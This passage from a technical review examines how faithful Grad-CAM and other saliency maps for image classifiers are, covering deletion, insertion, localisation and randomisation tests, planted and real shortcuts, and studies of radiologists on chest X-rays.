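| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention weights of all layers.

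With black patches, all the methods scored about the same as a random order, probably because the patches ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same maps did much better than random, so a test using only black patches as filler would have wrongly suggested that the maps were worthless. The two best methods also swapped places, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the filler changed their true order.

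A convolutional network has no equivalent of attention masking, because its filters slide over every position. Tests that remove pixels must therefore always replace them with other values.

A second pitfall is comparing class-specific maps with maps that are the same for every class, such as those based on attention alone. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, while HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. They conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from class information. But the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of a ReLU, so these scores don't isolate the effect of averaging.

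The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of its test scans correctly. A map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the ranking may differ for a more accurate network.

### Shapes on cluttered backgrounds

In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues tested the metrics on pictures in which the region that identified the class was known. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes' colour, size, angle and position varied at random. All six classes shared the same set of backgrounds, so the background carried no information about the class, and the test pictures used backgrounds unseen in training. The four networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied mainly on the shapes.

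They compared the maps from each of ten attribution methods with the true outline of the shape, then calculated how closely each metric tracked this agreement. ARCC tracked it best and average drop worst. They repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts can be removed individually. There, ARCC and ROAD were about equally good, and average drop was again last.

The result for average drop is convincing because it also follows from the formula and from Fake-CAM. ARCC's lead on the shapes is less convincing, because the shapes are often small and ARCC rewards small highlights, which should help it on this dataset. The study also applied the activation-map methods at the shallowest level of each network, where the maps are noisy, so it is most informative about how well a metric detects poor maps.

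The known answer only approximates what the network used. A network may distinguish a triangle from a square by one corner, and a map of that corner would match the full shape poorly. For an empty circle, the missing colour inside is evidence that the circle is not filled, but those pixels count as background. A fold in someone's coat might also look like a triangle and raise the score for that class. Domeniconi and colleagues count any highlight on the background as an error, even when it is correct, as it would be here. The blind-region experiment and the separated photographs of Rao and colleagues avoid this problem because the network has no access to the region in question.

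### How localisation scores can mislead

Localisation scores penalise a correct map if the network relies on the background, as the earlier car classifier relied on the highway, and they can also reward a wrong map. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them would learn to detect the cross. In the pointing game, a map that marked the cross would miss every time, and one that marked the tumour would get a perfect score even though the network hadn't used the tumour.

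On the brain scans, LayerCAM had the best pointing-game score of the single-layer methods, but its maps barely changed when the classifier head was randomised. A likely reason is that tumours produce strong activations whether or not the head uses them. The maps would probably have located the tumours about as often for a network that could no longer recognise them, although Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did not measure this.

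### Where the rankings disagree

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied all three kinds of test to the same classifier of brain scans, using 60 scans for the weight test, 180 for deletion and insertion, and 859 for the pointing game.

| Method | Correlation after randomising the head (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
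| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.442 | 0.840 | 25.4 |
| Low-rank weights | 0.307 | 0.453 | 0.845 | 25.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.465 | 0.823 | 19.9 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.549 | 0.695 | 7.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.515 | 0.766 | 23.6 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.492 | 0.806 | 30.7 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.556 | 0.706 | 12.2 |

Deletion and insertion rank the seven methods almost identically (rank correlation 0.93). The weight test's ranking correlates fairly well with deletion's (0.86) but only weakly with the pointing game's (0.21). LayerCAM accounts for most of the disagreement between the weight test and the pointing game.

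LayerCAM's removal scores are nearly as good as Grad-CAM's. Strong activations therefore often coincide with the evidence the network used, and a map that shows little besides those activations can do fairly well on a removal test. XGrad-CAM depends much more on the head than LayerCAM does, but it does worse on both removal scores.

Deletion and localisation rankings disagree more on photographs from PASCAL VOC. The five best methods on deletion were, in order, HiResCAM, low-rank weights, Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. Ranking these five by overlap with the annotated box nearly reverses the order, because overlap favours broad maps when the objects are large.

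Metrics meant to measure faithfulness can also disagree. In Poppi and colleagues' tests on ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM had the worst average drop of the four real methods but the best ADCC, because its maps were the smallest. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM had a higher insertion score than Grad-CAM (35.7% against 19.6%), even though its map gives the pixels practically no order.

Researchers can check a map with several tests. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used deletion, insertion and weight randomisation to check Grad-CAM maps of a sign-language classifier, and concluded that the classifier's predictions follow the signing hand. Agreement between these tests makes a gross error less likely, but Grad-CAM could pass all three and still highlight some areas that the network didn't use.

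Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, seek a map that is best on ten faithfulness metrics at once, including deletion and insertion. They prove that a map is optimal on all ten if, for every collection of pixel groups, its totals over the groups correlate as well as possible with the effects of removing them. The proof assumes that such a map exists, but some networks have none. Suppose either of two pixels, $a$ or $b$, is enough for the full score. Removing nothing or only $a$ has no effect, and removing both has the full effect. The map that best matches these three cases gives all the credit to $b$. If the second case removes only $b$ instead, the best match gives all the credit to $a$. No single map satisfies both, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any map is best on all ten metrics for this network.

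## Using the maps to find shortcuts and errors

A classifier can score well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the collected images but has nothing to do with the task. Ordinary test accuracy often doesn't reveal this because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, test images usually contain the same shortcuts as the training images. Heatmaps have helped uncover several shortcuts, but in controlled studies they have been much less useful to people who didn't already know what to look for.

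### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 image search results for each profession. The network did well on other images from the search engine but classified only 82% of the final test images correctly. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network labelled several female doctors "nurse" and male nurses "doctor". In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

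The researchers then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on what they call "a more balanced test set". In their examples, the new maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

It is unclear from the description whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test images, so part of the gain may reflect an easier test. The maps alone also didn't establish that gender was the problem, since the model could equally have been relying on glasses or a surgical cap when the map highlighted a face. The evidence for gender came from the pattern of errors and the counts of men and women in the training data. Sorting the errors by gender would have exposed the problem without any map, but only if someone had already thought to check gender.

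Medical images provide similar cases. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compared two skin-lesion classifiers that were equally good at ranking images by melanoma risk. The maps suggested that one relied on the dark corners of the photographs. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) described an audit of COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays, in which the networks relied on features such as text markers instead of signs of disease. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), radiologists first checked saliency maps for highlights on markers, arrows and image borders. The auditors then generated altered X-rays with a different COVID-19 status to see which features changed.

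### The first human studies

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with crowd workers. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, the fine-lined variant that fails weight randomisation tests.

In one experiment, 43 workers saw explanations of photographs that each contained two kinds of object, and had to say which kind each explanation depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Random guessing would give 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM helped only modestly.

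In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from AlexNet and the more accurate VGG-16 for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that explanations help people trust the better network. But guided backpropagation's pictures barely depend on the trained weights, so the workers may have responded largely to how the pictures looked. The study also didn't ask them to spot a wrong prediction.

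### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can test whether a map exposes a shortcut by planting one. Birchfield added a white 5×5 marker to the top left corner of every training image of a car and to none of the cat images. On marked test images, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on the marker. On unmarked images, it still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a pixel-level saliency map. The network may have learned to treat an empty corner as evidence for "cat". A highlight on an empty corner could alert a user to the shortcut, but this is an easy case because the marker never moves.

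Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) tested more realistic artefacts. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect an enlarged heart and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted occlusion to between 0% and 100% of the positive X-rays. The test images contained the same artefact in the same proportion, so measured performance rose as the network relied more on the artefact. To score the maps, they used only images whose prediction flipped when they added or removed the artefact, and measured how much of the artefact lay in the map's top 10% of pixels.

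Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of pixels, was the best method for an existing network. It found the tags very reliably but did poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues selected images on which the artefact had been shown to change the network's prediction, so these misses can't be explained by the artefact having no effect.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

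Both experiments measured highlights in a place known in advance, but a user who inspects a new classifier doesn't know where to look. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The researchers added a spurious signal, which was a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same signal to images of other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10%.

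They also compared maps using SSIM, an index of visual similarity. For hand X-rays with a tag, the faulty network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marked only the tag. Maps from a sound network that ignored the tag still scored 0.56. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it.

On X-rays without the tag, guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for the faulty and the sound network (a similarity score of 0.75). Plain gradients scored 0.37, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak similarity, but a user normally has no sound copy of the network to compare with. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

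In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). A randomly chosen half of the 200 learned in advance about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, not warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
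|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image. People who saw its heatmaps became more cautious about the faulty network, but not enough to reject it, even after a warning. Only warned participants who saw the importance of named concepts, such as "tag", rejected it.

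These tests did not include Grad-CAM, so the results apply to it only by analogy. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It uses a score meant to be comparable across all kinds of explanation to argue that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts.

Combining maps from many images may reveal shortcuts that single maps don't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) looks for regions whose importance across a dataset is linked to a shortcut. For portrait classifiers that had learned a gender shortcut, the method highlighted areas such as the lower face. On chest X-rays, the highlighted regions were more spread out because the shortcut was diffuse. Heatmaps are of little help with a shortcut that has no single location.

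### Do heatmaps improve decisions?

In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without and then with Grad-CAM maps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Because they always saw the maps second, familiarity with the images could account for part of both gains. The maps' highest points lay on the lesion in 91% of cases, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of misleading maps.

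*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) separates the effect of the map from that of the prediction. One radiologist and two trainees looked for a collapsed lung in 160 X-rays, first with the network's prediction and then with a map as well. They saw 70 Grad-CAM maps, 70 attention-based maps, ten maps drawn from the true outline and ten random ones. The last two groups help to show whether any map at all would sway a reader. Poolpol and colleagues report that the readers considered the attention-based maps useful, but this alone doesn't show that the maps improved diagnosis.

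Other evidence is less favourable. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study in which attribution maps helped people with image tasks no more than showing them similar training images did. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) cites a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations didn't offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

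### Maps and radiologists on chest X-rays

In the best-known medical benchmark, published in 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. The heatmaps consistently did worse than the radiologists, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

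*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which two radiologists outlined each finding and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark. The network was a DenseNet-121, explained with a method based on Grad-CAM. Averaged over nine findings, the map's highest point lay inside the outline 59.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the point the benchmark radiologists chose. Since the radiologists also missed the outline in about a fifth of cases, their score is a more useful comparison for the map than 100%.

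Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from another hospital and tested them on 520 findings from the same benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The two human hit rates differ partly because Gosai and colleagues weight each type of finding equally, while Chapagai and colleagues count each individual finding once.

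### Plausible maps and wrong predictions

A map that misses the exact lesion could still help flag errors if wrong predictions tended to come with odd-looking maps. Many studies can't test this because they examine only correct predictions. Clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, and found that 95% at least partly matched the expected abnormality. All 100 were for correctly classified images, so the review can't show whether the maps for errors looked different.

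Chapagai and colleagues included the errors when they examined 303,768 decisions per network at the training hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured plausibility as the map's lift with the whole chest as the target, which is high when the map is concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how often a correct positive finding had a higher value than a wrong one. A result of 0.5 means the measure is uninformative. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121, with the network's confidence for comparison.

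| Test site | Plausibility of the map | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

A map's plausibility helped identify errors only in Hanoi, where confidence was still a better guide. Adding plausibility to an error detector tuned at the training hospital made it slightly worse in Hanoi. Among predictions with similar confidence, those with more plausible maps were wrong slightly more often at the training hospital but less often in Hanoi. Much of this reversal is probably due to the different mix of findings at the two sites, because within single findings plausibility was mostly uninformative at both.

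The result is less surprising given that DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling, so its map only shows where the evidence behind the score is. A confident false positive requires strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a true positive.

However, the measure is coarse, because a highlight on the heart counts as plausible for a lung disease. A stricter check of location might detect more errors. Some findings marked wrong at the training hospital may have been right, since the labels there came from automated reading of radiology reports.

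### Why a map misses the lesion

A low hit rate can come from errors in the network or in the map. The simplest reason for a miss is that the network didn't detect the finding. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121's maps hit 54.1% of all annotated findings but 68.7% of those the network had classified as positive.

The network may also have detected the disease from something outside the outline. This could be a shortcut or a real sign that the annotators didn't mark, such as the swelling around gliomas in the brain scans.

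Finally, Grad-CAM itself may have failed. For the vision transformer, it agreed poorly with SHAP and with LIME, which hides groups of pixels and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP and LIME agreed much better with each other, which suggests that Grad-CAM caused many of the transformer's misses. For the DenseNet-121, the cell values are exact, but the map has only 10×10 cells, which makes small or thin findings hard to hit. The hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the training hospital and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi, though the network may also have used poorer evidence for the thickening.

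Attribution methods often disagree. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) found low agreement among LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and all three often missed the marked regions in 921 chest X-rays. In tests by Khadka and colleagues, the maps from their minimal sets of filters overlapped with radiologists' markings 4.4 times as much as Grad-CAM's did. This suggests that some of Grad-CAM's misses came from the method itself. But a minimal set leaves out filters that may also have contributed, so a closer match with the radiologists doesn't prove that a map is more faithful to the network.

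### Checking a suspicious map

Editing the image can separate these explanations. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a probability of 0.9 for pneumonia, and the map highlights a text marker instead of the diseased part of the lung. The user covers each region in turn and records the new probability:

| Lung region covered | Marker covered | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | The network used the marker |
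| 0.3 | 0.9 | The network used the lung, and the map was wrong |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The network needed both |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Either is enough, or the evidence is elsewhere |

In the last case, covering both regions at once shows whether either would have been enough. Covering a region of the same size elsewhere is a useful control because the patch itself may disturb the network, as in deletion tests.

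Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe a more realistic alternative, the Swap Test. The test takes a patch from a brain scan that a network has classified as Alzheimer's disease, copies it into the same position in several healthy people's scans, and averages the changes in score. This shows whether the patch can shift a prediction in another image, but not whether the original prediction depended on it. The method suits brain scans because the same anatomy appears in roughly the same place. In the photographs of doctors and nurses, one would have to edit the hairstyle instead.

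A user who suspects that a network uses some feature as a shortcut can also add that feature to images of other classes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to identify faulty networks. If adding a text marker turns many healthy X-rays into "pneumonia", the network relies on the marker, whatever the heatmaps show. Adebayo and colleagues also advise computing the map on images that contain the suspected feature, and for the class it is thought to indicate.

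These tests need more than a few examples. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that shortcuts can vary in position and occur only in some images, and tests whether acting on the mapped regions changes a trained network's performance. Heatmaps cannot replace such measurements. When Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches in 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the change in score and Grad-CAM's values was only 0.254.

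Even a confirmed shortcut may do little damage if it rarely leads to a wrong prediction. To measure the damage, the user needs test images in which the shortcut and the correct label disagree, and should report accuracy on them separately. If the network uses gender to distinguish doctors from nurses, for example, these would be images of female doctors and male nurses.
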